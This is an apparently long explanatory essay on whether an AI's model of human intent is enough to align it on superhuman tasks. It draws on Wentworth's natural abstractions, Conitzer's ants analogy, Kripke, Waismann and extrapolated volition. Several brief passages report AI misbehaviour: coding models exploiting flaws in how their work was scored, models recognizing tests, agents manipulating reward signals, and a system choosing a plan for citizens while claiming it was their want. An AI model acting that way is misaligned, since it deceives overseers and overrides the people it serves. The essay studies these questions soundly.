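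Three years later, in *The Plan − 2023 Version*, Wentworth still expected the part about concepts to work and still thought reward was the problem. He quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, who argues that raters' errors are regular and "compactly describable". In the invented example, the raters' mistakes would then take perhaps 5 extra bits to specify instead of 30, and even the noisy labels would be enough to reveal them. Wentworth's own plan is to find the concept of a suitable goal inside a trained network and direct the system's search at it, without relying on reward to connect the two. In 2024 he put the probability that AI systems will think in concepts fundamentally alien to people, as Yudkowsky believes, at perhaps 10 to 20%. The plan had changed little by *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), which described how networks come to represent the structure of the world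 as still "a wide open area".

### Wants that nobody has expressed

Even a system that acts on its model of intent will encounter outcomes that people have never shown any attitude toward. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx calls this the value generalization problem. People can communicate only some of their values, and an AI system has to predict the rest. A more capable system can affect more outcomes, so it has more to predict. A music service can guess what a listener will like from the habits of other listeners, but nobody has data on reactions to something that has never happened.

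De Font-Reaulx's answer is that values depend on one another in ways that make them predictable. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is confident that the cousin does not want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. The conclusion follows from the cousin's likely wish to stay healthy and some facts about scorpions. In general, people value many things because they expect them to lead to something else. If r(o) is how much a person values an outcome o for its own sake, and o affects other outcomes x, his formula simplifies to

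V(o) = r(o) + Σ [V(x) − V(not x)] · [P(x | o) − P(x | not o)],

where P is the person's own estimate of the chances. Suppose Miriam rates having the flu at −100 and avoiding it at 0, and believes that a vaccine cuts the risk from 10% to 4%. Avoiding the flu is then 6 percentage points likelier with the vaccine, which makes it worth 6 to her. If she rates the jab itself at −1, the total is 5. An observer who knows what she thinks of flu can predict that she will want the vaccine, and one who sees her get it can infer that she wants to avoid the flu.

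An ordinary utility function records how much someone values each outcome but not why. As de Font-Reaulx notes, a system that infers only the numbers might conclude that Miriam finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. The same problem arises with the chess players who like giving check.

The argument works best for catastrophes. No one has shown by their behaviour how they feel about a disaster that has never happened, but it would destroy things that nearly everyone values, so their attitude should be easy to infer. Superhuman plans are harder, partly because P stands for the person's beliefs, which may be false. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of someone who values smoking only because they think it is harmless, and leaves open whether an AI should help them smoke. With plan D, nearly everyone's beliefs about the effects would be wrong or missing, so a system would face that choice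 all the time. It could use accurate probabilities instead, which would bring it closer to V, but it would then be acting on wants that people don't yet have.

The other difficulty is that every chain of reasons ends in things people value for their own sake. Someone who knows that citizens value both security and the freedom to choose their work still needs to know how much of one they would give up for the other, and may not be able to infer this from the structure of their other values.

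### From representing a want to acting on it

A system can model what people want without sharing their goals, as a con artist does with a victim. One commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* expected AI systems that predict people to represent human values quite explicitly, but saw little reason to expect those representations to shape the systems' own goals in ways people would like. Another doubted that machine learning can reliably give a system whatever goal its builders choose, even when the system already has the right concept. Wentworth agreed, and said his hopes mostly don't depend on that kind of training.

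Defenders of alignment by default reply that feedback doesn't have to create good goals from nothing. According to Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?*, pretraining on human text gives a model norms as well as knowledge, and later training works because it selects from those norms. On this view, the model keeps its good disposition when developers turn it into an agent, and its misconduct resembles that of an employee with vague instructions and too little supervision. Adrià Garriga-Alonso's *It's really difficult to get AIs to be dishonest or evil* makes a related case, stressing how strongly current models resist prompts to be dishonest or evil. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he thinks current methods will be enough. It adds that David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention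 Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%.

One respondent to Garriga-Alonso argued that the past year had made the problem look at least as hard as before. Coding models had exploited flaws in how developers scored their work, and models increasingly recognized when someone was testing them. The respondent was especially worried about large amounts of reinforcement learning on long tasks, where developers reward results and struggle to specify the right limits. Superhuman tasks may need a lot of this training because there are no human solutions to copy. The evidence that lightly adjusted models behave well is therefore weakest for superhuman tasks, which are the most important ones for the sufficiency argument.

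The appeal to pretraining also brings the argument much closer to the case for human-like outputs. If a system behaves well because it has absorbed human norms of conduct, its safety depends partly on its acting as a decent person would, so a model of what people want is not enough on its own.

Those who want to keep the original argument could try to connect the model of intent directly to behaviour. The chess program Maia-2 is some evidence that this could work, since retraining only its last layer made it act on knowledge it already had. But this retraining needs correct answers, which strong engines can supply for chess moves but nobody can supply for economic plans. Wentworth's approach doesn't need such answers, because it looks for the concept inside the network, although he noted in 2020 that researchers don't know what form a representation of values would take. He has also described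 an early test of a related idea, in which he searched for a simple probabilistic model inside equations that describe how *E. coli* bacteria move in response to chemicals. The answer was extremely unstable because such a model could be read into the equations in too many ways.

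## The case that human wants are undefined beyond human understanding

A model of what people want can be accurate only if those wants are definite. Someone who wants to win at chess wants something definite even when the win takes 517 moves, because the rules define winning. Some philosophers and computer scientists suspect that nothing defines what people want when the outcomes are ones nobody can conceive of. If they are right, even a system with perfect knowledge of human psychology could not tell which of those outcomes people want, because there would be no answer to find.

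### Humans in the service of ants

An option that no person could think of is hard to illustrate, because anyone who gives an example has thought of it. Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* avoids this problem by putting humans in the AI's place and ants in ours. Conitzer imagines that ants have aligned humans with their interests, so that humans do what the ants want by the ants' own concepts, rather than what a kindly human thinks is good for ants. The chapter, written for *Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Nyholm, Kasirzadeh and Zerilli, 2026), consists largely of seven short memoirs by such humans. Conitzer assumes that each kind of alignment is feasible and asks only whether it would be worth having.

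In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for their colonies, spear anteaters and take no interest in anything else. When the ants start dying of a disease, the humans don't know what to do, because they have never studied disease. In the next five memoirs, the humans have more freedom in different ways.

| What the humans may do | What happens |
|---|---|
| Anything that brings them the satisfaction of killing anteaters | They breed anteaters on vast farms and release them beside the colonies in order to spear them |
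| Study the world, but help the ants only in the old ways | They identify the fungus that is killing the ants and do nothing about it |
| Inform the ants, but never act | They can report where food and predators are, but cannot explain infection |
| Act on their own theories, but only in ways an ant would recognize | They steer infected ants away from the colony, but may not develop an antifungal |
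| Anything that leaves the ants' way of life unchanged | They fill the galaxy with laboratories that protect the ants, who never leave Earth |

Humans who understand the fungus but keep building bridges are much like an AI system that copies human actions. The anteater farms are what a powerful search produces when its reward is badly chosen. Conitzer points out that in most stories of this kind, people could have seen the disaster coming. The ants, however, could not have foreseen the farms, and nobody could explain the farms to them afterwards.

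The seventh memoir is the most relevant here because its humans act on a model of what the ants want. The narrator is an engineer who works on spaceships meant to accelerate some ants to nearly the speed of light, so that time passes more slowly for them and they can watch other colonies develop at high speed. The Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences has decided that the ants would probably want this. Its members gave up asking the ants long ago. They study the ants' behaviour and the little communication that is possible, and try to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. They have many competing theories about how to do this, and the spaceship decision was controversial.

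Conitzer doubts that the Council's question means anything, because ants that could comprehend such options would have to be different from actual ants. The Council might settle on something simpler, such as maximizing the ants' pleasure minus their pain. But that choice would mainly reflect the humans' own opinion of what is good for ants, and people who talk about aligning AI usually hope humans will have more say than the ants would.

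The analogy is unfair to people in some ways. People often wonder what they would want if they knew more, which an ant has presumably never done. They can also ask for explanations and leave instructions for cases they haven't thought of. So the comparison holds only if an AI system has options that no amount of explanation could convey. Conitzer acknowledges that many alignment researchers may have milder situations in mind, and describes five.

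The problem would shrink most if AI systems didn't understand much more than people can. A talented person might then nearly match their understanding of any one topic after a lifetime of study, or people might do so over a few generations, and could still contribute usefully to decisions. Conitzer is sceptical, because this scenario assumes that nothing important lies permanently beyond human understanding. People still have no good intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century, which is some evidence against that assumption.

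Conitzer finds it more realistic that a system might be vastly better than people at a few things, such as speed or engineering, without understanding the world better overall. A shallow imitator of people could also be dangerous just because of its speed and scale. In both cases the danger comes from actions that people can understand, so they can say what they want to prevent. Another system might be able to build a superintelligence without being one itself. People might simply want to stop it, though if they asked it for help, it would probably understand no better than they do how things look to a superintelligence.

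Finally, an AI might understand everything except what it is like to be human, much as a colour scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room doesn't know what it is like to see red. There is then a fact about what people want, and the AI only lacks some information. The thirty-year economic plan probably falls between this case and the ants. With enough help, citizens could understand a good part of a forecast, but perhaps not the institutions that matter most in it.

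### Why past behaviour fits many rules

The suspicion behind the seventh memoir has an older relative in the philosophy of language. In a 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein, Saul Kripke asked what makes it true that a person means one thing and not another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out the argument with a sum. Suppose Jones has never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different operation, *quaddition*:

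x ⊕ y = x + y if x and y are both below 57, and 5 otherwise.

Every sum Jones has ever done fits both operations. The sceptic says that if she wants to use "plus" as she always has, she should answer 5.

The sceptic challenges Jones to find the fact that makes it true that she meant addition, even if she has perfect knowledge of her past and her own mind. A rule she once memorized can't be that fact, because the words of the rule could have equally odd meanings. Her dispositions, meaning the answers she would give if asked, don't settle it either, because some numbers are too large for any person to add, and the sceptic can redefine quaddition so that it differs from addition only for those numbers.

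The puzzle also applies to wants, because a desire divides future events into those that would satisfy it and those that wouldn't. If we replace the sums with a lifetime of choices, and 57 with the human evaluation limit, nothing in Jones's history seems able to determine what she wants beyond it.

This argument proves too much, because the same reasoning would show that there is no fact about what Jones wants for breakfast tomorrow. Kripke himself called the conclusion that nobody ever means anything "insane and intolerable", and no one seriously believes that 68 + 57 lacks an answer. Showing that wants are undefined specifically beyond human understanding would require a problem with those cases that doesn't also apply to ordinary wants like Jones's.

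### Words that were never meant for the new case

Friedrich Waismann's 1945 idea of *open texture* comes closer. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) explains that a word has open texture if there could be a case where neither its established use nor the facts determine whether it applies. Waismann imagined a cat that grows to a gigantic size or comes back from the dead. Neither the established use of "cat" nor the facts would determine whether this was a very unusual cat or a new species.

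"Mother" is a more practical example, which Shapiro and Roberts take from the philosopher Simon Blackburn. For most of history, the woman whose egg became a child was also the woman who gave birth to it, so nobody had to decide which of these made her the mother. Suppose one woman supplies the egg, another carries the pregnancy and a third brings up the child. We can know everything about all three women and still be unable to say which one is the real mother, because people have never given the word a meaning that covers this case.

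Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. People can remove much of the vagueness in "tall" by agreeing on a height, say 1.835 metres, because they know where the doubt lies. They can't fully remove the open texture of "mother" this way, because they don't know in advance which aspects of motherhood new inventions will separate.

Many of the words people use to express their wants could fail in the same way. Suppose citizens want everyone to choose their work freely. Under plan D, the strange plan that works, nobody forces anyone into a job, but the schools have shaped which jobs people find attractive. All schools do this to some extent, so the citizens' ordinary idea of free choice is compatible with some of it. If the schools under plan D do it thoroughly and deliberately, that idea may not determine whether the citizens got what they wanted.

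This argument is easy to overstate. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticizes Waismann for not satisfactorily separating questions of meaning from questions of knowledge. A case with no answer is different from a case whose answer nobody knows. Even if no citizen can say whether she wants plan D, there may still be a fact about whether she does. Open cases are also easy to deal with. Shapiro and Roberts note that speakers can decide how to apply the word, let it have two meanings, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother". But each of these adds something to the old usage. An AI system that applied "free choice" to plan D on the citizens' behalf would be making such a decision for them.

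### Are some interpretations better than others?

Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, replied to Kripke's sceptic that some interpretations are better than others, even when they fit a person's behaviour equally well. He first showed how serious the problem is for wants. To interpret a person, we assign probabilities and values to the ways the world might be, and check that her behaviour makes sense given both. But two possible worlds might differ only in places she will never observe, which are pleasant in one world and horrible in the other, so she could never tell the two worlds apart.

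| Reading of the person | Pleasant world: probability, value | Horrible world: probability, value | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.9, +10 | 0.1, −10 | 8 |
| Perverse | 0.1, −10 | 0.9, +10 | 8 |

The ordinary reading of a person's behaviour is that she likes pleasant things and expects them, while the perverse reading is that she likes horrible things and expects those. Both readings predict the same behaviour, because swapping the numbers for how much she likes and expects each kind of thing leaves the expected value unchanged.

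Lewis's solution relies on the idea that some properties, which he called *natural*, mark real divisions in the world, while others group things arbitrarily. When several interpretations fit, the correct one tends to be the one in which what a person means and wants is more natural. Addition is a better interpretation than quaddition because, as Lewis put it, "quadding is worse by a disjunction", meaning that its definition needs an extra "or else". In the same way, a person who acts as though she wants a long life does want one. The alternative, that she wants a long life unless she was born on a Monday, in which case she wants to live for an even number of weeks, is less natural. People can mean quaddition, but they mean addition unless they do something special to change that.

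The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews several objections. Paul Boghossian sees no single idea of naturalness that covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. Another objection is that people usually know what they mean without studying how the world is divided, which would be mysterious if those divisions helped determine their meaning. James Shaw has recently defended a similar reply that relies only on everyday ideas of regularity. On his account, Jones means addition because addition is the most uniform continuation of her earlier sums.

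For superhuman tasks, the bigger difficulty is that naturalness rules out only the silly interpretations. "The woman who supplied the egg" and "the woman who gave birth" are both reasonable ways to continue using "mother". Free choice can likewise mean choice that nobody forces or choice that nobody has engineered. Lewis gives a good reason to believe that people have definite wants about breakfast and long life, but his reply may not decide between plans that separate things which have always gone together. Whether it does depends on how many sharp divisions the world contains. Alignment researchers approach part of this question through the *pointers problem*, the problem of identifying what in the world corresponds to the things people's wants are about. In one case Conitzer mentions, people care about what happens to ghosts and the AI discovers that there are none.

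### When the model of the world changes

Even a machine with a precise, written-down goal can have this problem. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc considers an agent whose goal refers to its *ontology*, the set of things and properties it uses to describe the world. For example, a programmer might tell the agent to keep a room at a certain temperature, and define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent replaces its classical physics with quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects. The agent would then have an *ontological crisis*, because its goal would no longer refer to anything in its model.

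De Blanc's proposal is to translate. Let U give a value to each state s of the old model. A map φ takes each state s′ of the new model to a set of probabilities over the old states. The value of s′ is then

U′(s′) = Σ φ(s | s′) · U(s), summing over the old states s.

Mathematicians write this as U ∘ φ, which means "apply φ, then U". The result depends heavily on φ. De Blanc looks for a φ, and a second map in the opposite direction, that let each model stand in for the other as well as possible. Translating a state into the other model, predicting an action's effect there and translating the result back should give the same prediction as the first model. The two models should also predict the same observations for the agent.

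De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent can step left or right, and can detect only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It starts with a model in which the corridor has four squares, then gets a correct model with five. In the best solution his program found, the new ends correspond to the old ends, and the new middle square corresponds to each of the two old inner squares with a probability of about one half. The right end still has a value of 1 and every other square has 0, as most people would expect.

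But a goal at the end of the corridor is an easy case. Suppose the agent had wanted to stand on the second square from the left. Here are the new values under three maps that differ only on the middle square.

| New square | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle counts as old square 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle counts as old square 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half of each | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

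The first two maps are mirror images, and de Blanc's measure treats left and right alike, so they score equally well. Yet they give opposite answers about whether an agent on the middle square has what it wanted. The blended map gives 0.5, which is a reasonable compromise, but nothing in the original goal made the middle square half as good as the second one.

"Mother" works the same way. The goal of having children grow up with their mothers refers to an old model in which each child has one mother. One map counts the woman who supplied the egg as the mother, and the other counts the woman who gave birth. Both maps give the same answer for every family that existed before a woman could give birth to a child from another woman's egg, so past cases give no basis for choosing between them.

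An agent can avoid ontological crises if its goal refers only to its own sensory inputs, because those stay the same when its model of the world changes. De Blanc rejected this approach because people care about the world itself, and an agent whose goal is a signal may manipulate that signal. He called his own method ad hoc and hoped that others would study how people reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes.

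### What people would want if they knew more

When people discover that their ideas don't fit the world, they often revise what they want after reflection. Some philosophers build this into the definition of a good life. Peter Railton, for instance, proposed that a person's good is what they would want themselves to want if they were fully and vividly informed and made no errors of reasoning. The phrase "want themselves to want" is needed because a fully informed version of you might long to work on a difficult mathematical problem, which has little to do with what is good for you. The informed version therefore acts as an adviser to the actual person.

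*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed something similar as the goal for a powerful AI, but for humanity as a whole instead of one person. According to the definition quoted in *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, this is what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were the people they want to be, and had developed together for longer. It includes only the extrapolated wishes that converge.

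If such a process leads to a single answer, then V has a value for plan D after all, even though no living person could work it out. The Council's question about the ants would also have an answer in principle.

The idea works well for factual mistakes. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of a man who wants his puppy to be happy, but whose "puppy" is an unfeeling robot. If he knew this, he would stop wanting it to be happy. But Carlsmith, who has been sympathetic to such theories, argues that most human values aren't like this. People have conflicting desires and no fixed list of final goals. The idealization therefore has to create a consistent set of values from those desires, and the result may depend on the method.

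One worry is that what a person wants after learning more depends on the order in which she learns it. Suppose a citizen gives security and free choice of work equal weights of 0.5. Reading a prison memoir moves her weight on free choice halfway toward 1, and reading a history of famine moves it halfway toward 0. If she reads the memoir first, the weight rises to 0.75 and then falls to 0.375. If she reads the history first, it falls to 0.25 and then rises to 0.625. Now suppose plan D scores 9 for security and 3 for free choice, while a familiar plan scores 5 and 8. After reading the same two books, she prefers plan D by 6.75 to 6.125 if she read the memoir first, but the familiar plan by 6.875 to 5.25 if she read the history first.

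No rule determines how much a memoir should change what someone cares about, which weakens the reply that an ideal reader wouldn't be swayed by the order. Beliefs about facts do have such a rule, Bayes' theorem, which gives the same answer whatever order the evidence comes in. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods and reliably turns its readers into egoists. Altruists might call this brainwashing before they read the novel, but would call it an insight afterwards.

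The other worry is that the idealized person may no longer be the same person. Literally full information would require a mind far larger than a human one, so Carlsmith imagines taking advice from a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. The adviser's ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny, flowing mirrors, which compute something that no human concept covers and that the adviser describes as a bit like happiness, but probably not conscious. The adviser warns Carlsmith that creating a world of puppies playing in the grass instead would be a ridiculous mistake. The adviser may see something precious that Carlsmith can't, or it may have become an alien with his name. Similarly, if a dog's mind were expanded to the size of a galaxy, few owners would consult it about whether to put the dog down.

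The literature on Kripke's puzzle contains a similar point, that what Jones would do with a hugely enlarged brain may reveal very little about Jones as she is. One proposal is that Jones means addition because, with a brain the size of the universe, she would add even the largest numbers correctly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that with such a brain she would also outplay Magnus Carlsen, and nobody thinks this gives her the potential to become world chess champion.

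It is also unclear who should choose the procedure for extrapolating people's wants. Facts alone don't determine how to resolve a conflict between two desires. If people's present attitudes determine the procedure, it may include their present mistakes, and some people would happily choose to stop learning early. If their idealized attitudes determine it, the definition is circular. Later approval is weak evidence that the procedure was right, because a person brainwashed into wanting only paperclips would approve of the brainwashing. Yudkowsky's definition lets what we would wish determine the method of extrapolation, so it has the same problems.

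Adding more people makes agreement harder. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to settle an abstract question about a mathematical game. *CEV*, another online post, argues that people are more alike in their everyday practical thinking than in their distant ideals, so "the more we extrapolate, the harder coherence becomes". It suggests first finding what people have in common and then extrapolating from that.

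Idealization can still be useful despite these objections. Nobody has shown that different procedures diverge, and even if they do in places, hardly any plausible idealized version of Carlsmith would want to spend his life eating bricks or torturing cats. In the same way, the word "bald" clearly applies to some people even though no exact number of hairs separates them from everyone else. Carlsmith concludes that far enough from ordinary life, people have to decide what to value and cannot just discover it. This is also why he cares whether AI systems do philosophy in a human-like way.

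Conitzer considers a different solution, that there may be moral facts that don't depend on what anyone wants. A superintelligent AI would probably be better than people at finding these facts, which could settle which plan is best, but people might not want that plan. Conitzer's example is a moral truth that requires the AI to let humanity slowly die out and to fill the universe with a society of lizards. Because so much depends on such questions, Conitzer suggests that aligning a superintelligence may be "philosophy-complete", meaning that doing it really well would require solving every problem in philosophy. The term comes from computer science, where researchers often find methods that work reasonably well on the hardest problems even when they can't solve them efficiently.

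### Whether missing facts would dissolve the alignment problem

A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* answered all such doubts by arguing that if there were no fact about what you want overall, there would be no fact about whether an AI is aligned with you, and so no alignment problem. People clearly do have that problem, the commenter reasoned, so there must be a fact about what they want overall.

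The participant was replying to someone who had said that it is easy to state what a goal requires but hard to say what a human's goal is. For example, someone who wants to survive still drives a car. They may want survival above all and misjudge the risk, or they may judge the risk well and want something more complicated. The defender answered that this shows only that wants are hard to infer from behaviour, and that knowledge of the brain and of evolution would help. The doubter replied that knowledge of evolution helps only if you already know what evolved creatures tend to want.

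The short answer is a good reply to the claim that wants are undefined everywhere, but not to the claim that they are undefined in some places. To see why, consider every version of V that defensibly extends what people want to new cases. We can call one outcome *definitely better* than another if it scores higher on every such version. Suppose there are three versions, with invented scores.

| Outcome | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
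|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plan C, dazzling with a hidden fault | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Plan A, a familiar reform | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Plan D, strange | 9 | 3 | 6 |

Plan A is better than plan C, and plan C is better than extinction, on all three versions. So it is a fact that a system is misaligned if it kills everyone or persuades people to accept plan C. But plan D is better than plan A on two versions and worse on the other. The versions aren't votes, so the majority doesn't settle the question, and there is no fact about which of the two plans people want.

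If this view is right, alignment is a real problem, and human wants are well defined when it comes to the catastrophes that worry people most. The view is a bigger challenge to the argument that a model of intent is enough, because that argument relies on the model to rank excellent solutions that no person would have thought of. Some of those solutions may have no correct ranking to learn. If a system chose plan D anyway and described it as what the citizens wanted, it would have made the choice for them.

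How much is undefined depends on which versions of a human mind count as defensible. If every mind that could grow out of a human one counts, then for almost any outcome, even extinction, some version will prefer it, so hardly any outcome is definitely better than another. If only versions that people today could recognize as their own count, then extinction is definitely bad. But those versions may give little guidance on outcomes that people today cannot understand.

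## What natural-abstraction views say about human wants

People express their wants in their own concepts, such as "mother", "free choice" and "happy". An AI system that describes the world differently can serve those wants only if it can work out what those concepts refer to. Wentworth thinks this is often possible, because many human concepts capture patterns that any capable mind would find useful. If he is right about the concepts that matter, what people want may remain definite in situations further beyond human understanding than the puzzles about addition and motherhood suggest.

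### Wants about things nobody can check

In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth starts from the fact that people want things to be true, not just to seem true. You might want a friend who disappeared ten years ago to be living happily somewhere, even though you will never find out. If nothing you do affects your friend, an observer can't learn about this want from your choices.

People cared about each other's happiness long before anyone had heard of quantum fields, so what they want isn't a particular arrangement of matter at the lowest physical level. Happiness, friends and trees are *latent variables*, which people infer from what they see and hear. What people want therefore depends on variables in their own models of the world, yet they care about the real things and not their estimates of them. The pointers problem is to find out what, if anything, those variables correspond to in the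 world or in another mind's model.

Some human wants may be about things that don't exist, like the ghosts in Conitzer's example. If there are no ghosts, an AI can't make them happy, and it is unclear what else would count as helping someone who wants them to be happy. More ordinary wants can have a milder version of this problem. People often talk about depression as a single condition that causes low mood, poor sleep and loss of interest, but it may be a group of problems that keep each other going. An AI that modeled it as a group of problems might have no variable for depression, though people would still have good reason to want to be rid of it.

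In other cases the thing exists, but the person's model of the world can't represent it. Wentworth's example is genetic engineering, which might not fit into a premodern thinker's model. If an AI asked such a person whether to edit a gene, it would learn very little from the answer about what the person wanted.

The problem also undermines some obvious ways of teaching an AI what people want. Suppose it shows people pictures from several possible futures and asks them to rank the futures. One future contains a genocide in a remote country, which people notice only if the pictures include news reports of mass graves. The AI may conclude that people mainly want genocides to stay out of the news. It could ask them to rank its actions instead, but then they would have to predict the consequences using their own limited model of the world. The AI will make the same mistakes as people if it relies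 on their model, but its own model may not include the things they care about.

### Concepts that many minds would share

Wentworth thinks the problem can be solved for concepts such as "tree". Trees occur all over the world, and examining one teaches you something about the others. An alien with a completely different way of thinking could notice this too. According to his natural abstraction hypothesis, a wide range of minds will settle on roughly the same concepts, including most of the ones people use.

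The main reason is that most details of a thing make no predictable difference to anything far away. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), a summary and critique of Wentworth's work, gives the example of a mouse running from a cat. The mouse doesn't need to know how each hair on the cat moves, because noise soon washes out any effect of that movement. It does need to know the cat's position and direction, as would almost any other creature near the cat, whatever it was trying to do.

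Wentworth gives another reason in *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP. A baby can learn the word "apple" from one or two examples. If an image contains a million bits, there are 2 to the power of 2^1,000,000 ways to sort all possible images into apples and everything else, and a learner with no expectations would need about 2^1,000,000 examples to find the right one. Babies must therefore already have a good idea of what sort of thing a word might refer to. This may be because there are relatively few concepts worth naming in the world. But babies also have similar brains, so their agreement is weaker evidence about which concepts machines would learn.

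### When one mind's concept must exist in another's

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a theorem about when concepts are certain to carry over from one agent to another. Two agents, Alice and Bob, have each learned a model of the same environment, and both can observe two parts of it, X₁ and X₂. Alice uses a latent variable A to explain what the parts have in common. Bob uses a latent variable B, which may be completely different from A. The theorem uses three conditions.

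- *Agreement on observables*: Alice and Bob give the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂.
- *Mediation*: once you know the latent variable, X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂. For Alice, this means P(X₁, X₂ | A) = P(X₁ | A) · P(X₂ | A).
- *Redundancy*: you can work out the latent variable from either part alone, so A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

A latent variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a *natural latent*. Suppose Alice and Bob agree on the observables, and Alice's latent A and Bob's latent B both satisfy mediation. Then Alice can be certain that A is a function of B, whatever latent Bob uses, if and only if A is natural.

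Temperature is the standard example. Let X₁ and X₂ be the positions and speeds of the molecules in two separate regions of a gas that has reached equilibrium in a container. You can estimate the temperature very precisely from either region, which gives redundancy. Once you know the temperature, knowing the details of one region gives you almost no further help in predicting the other, which gives mediation. So anyone who can fully explain what the two regions have in common must have the information we call temperature, even if they have no word for it.

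A variable can satisfy one condition without satisfying the other. A complete list of the molecules in the first region satisfies mediation but fails redundancy, because you can't recover it from the second region. Whether the gas is hotter than 100 degrees satisfies redundancy, because you can determine it from either region. But it fails mediation, because even when you know the gas is above 100 degrees, learning that one region is at 300 degrees gives you a lot more information about the other.

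To prove this, suppose A is natural. Alice and Bob agree on the observables, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) always match in Bob's model as well as in Alice's. Once B is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent by mediation, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. Two independent quantities can be certain to match only if neither can vary. Fixing B therefore fixes A, so A is a function of B.

If A is a function of every latent variable Bob might use, it must satisfy the redundancy condition, which requires A to be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, because once you know X₁ it can't tell you anything more about X₂, so A must be a function of X₁. He could also use X₂, so A must be a function of X₂ too.

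If Alice and Bob both have natural latents for the same observables, each latent can be calculated from the other, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. But some pairs of observables have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if some quantity always has the same value in both observables and accounts for everything they have in common.

### Two batches of coin flips

Real concepts meet these conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version of the theorem that allows for errors. They measure the errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. In their example, Carol has a coin with an unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and records the median result, which is whichever of heads or tails came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips.

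The bias satisfies mediation exactly, because once you know it, the first batch of flips gives you no more information about the second. The median is approximately redundant, because the two batches nearly always have the same median. If you see only the second batch, your average uncertainty about the median of the first is 0.058 bits. A rough check gives the same answer. The batches are likely to have different medians only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which has a probability of about 0.06, and in those cases the uncertainty is close to one bit.

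Write ε_med for the error in mediation and ε_red for the error in redundancy. According to the theorem, anyone who knows the bias can work out the median with a remaining uncertainty of at most

ε_med + 2ε_red = 0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits.

The true figure is about 0.04 bits, so the limit is loose but has the right order of magnitude. Small failures of the conditions therefore do limited damage to the translation, at least on average.

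### What this would mean for human wants

Suppose a person's wants depend only on a natural latent A, and u(A) is how much they want each possible value of A. If the AI's latent variable is B, then A = g(B) for some function g, and the AI can calculate u(g(B)) without thinking in human terms. With an exact natural latent there is only one translation, at least for situations that both minds consider possible, whereas in de Blanc's corridor two equally good translations gave opposite answers about the middle square.

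Wentworth and Lorell don't apply their conditions to solutions that no person could conceive. Doing so is speculative, but it separates some easy cases from harder ones.

Suppose an AI cures malaria with a molecule so complicated that no biologist will ever understand how it works. The person and the AI need to agree only about the chosen observables, which could be two blood samples taken from the same patient on the same day. Infection is redundant because either sample shows whether the patient has malaria, however the cure works. It isn't a full natural latent, because the samples also share things that infection doesn't explain, such as the patient's blood group. But the proof that A is a function of B requires only that A be redundant and that B mediate, meaning that B explains everything the samples have in common. If the AI's variables do that, they must also determine whether the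 patient is infected, so the person's want to be free of malaria carries over easily to the AI's concepts.

People also have many wants that they don't think to mention. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth imagines asking an AI how to make a material with unusual properties. People would also want the AI not to cover the whole Earth in solar panels to power the process, but they probably wouldn't think to say so. He considers the list of such conditions endless. Natural abstractions would help by narrowing down what these unstated wants could be about, since people care about large, familiar things such as trees and other people, and hardly ever about individual molecules.

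Plan D, the strange economic plan that works, is much harder. The theorem requires agreement on observables. The citizens and the AI may make the same predictions about shops and schools today, but the citizens have no predictions about institutions they can't imagine. They could get the same probabilities by adopting the AI's forecast, but that wouldn't give them a concept that explains what the different parts of the forecast have in common, which the theorem also requires.

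The citizens might form new concepts after living under the plan. Chan, Lang and Jenner describe Wentworth's view that people who have never seen snow will recognize it as a distinct kind of thing when they first encounter it, and that general minds can learn natural abstractions in the same way. But a larger mind may track more detail than a human brain can handle, and a plan that runs to a hundred thousand pages could well involve such detail. Even when the citizens can learn the new concepts, the wants they form about them will be new, while the theorem is about translating wants they already have.

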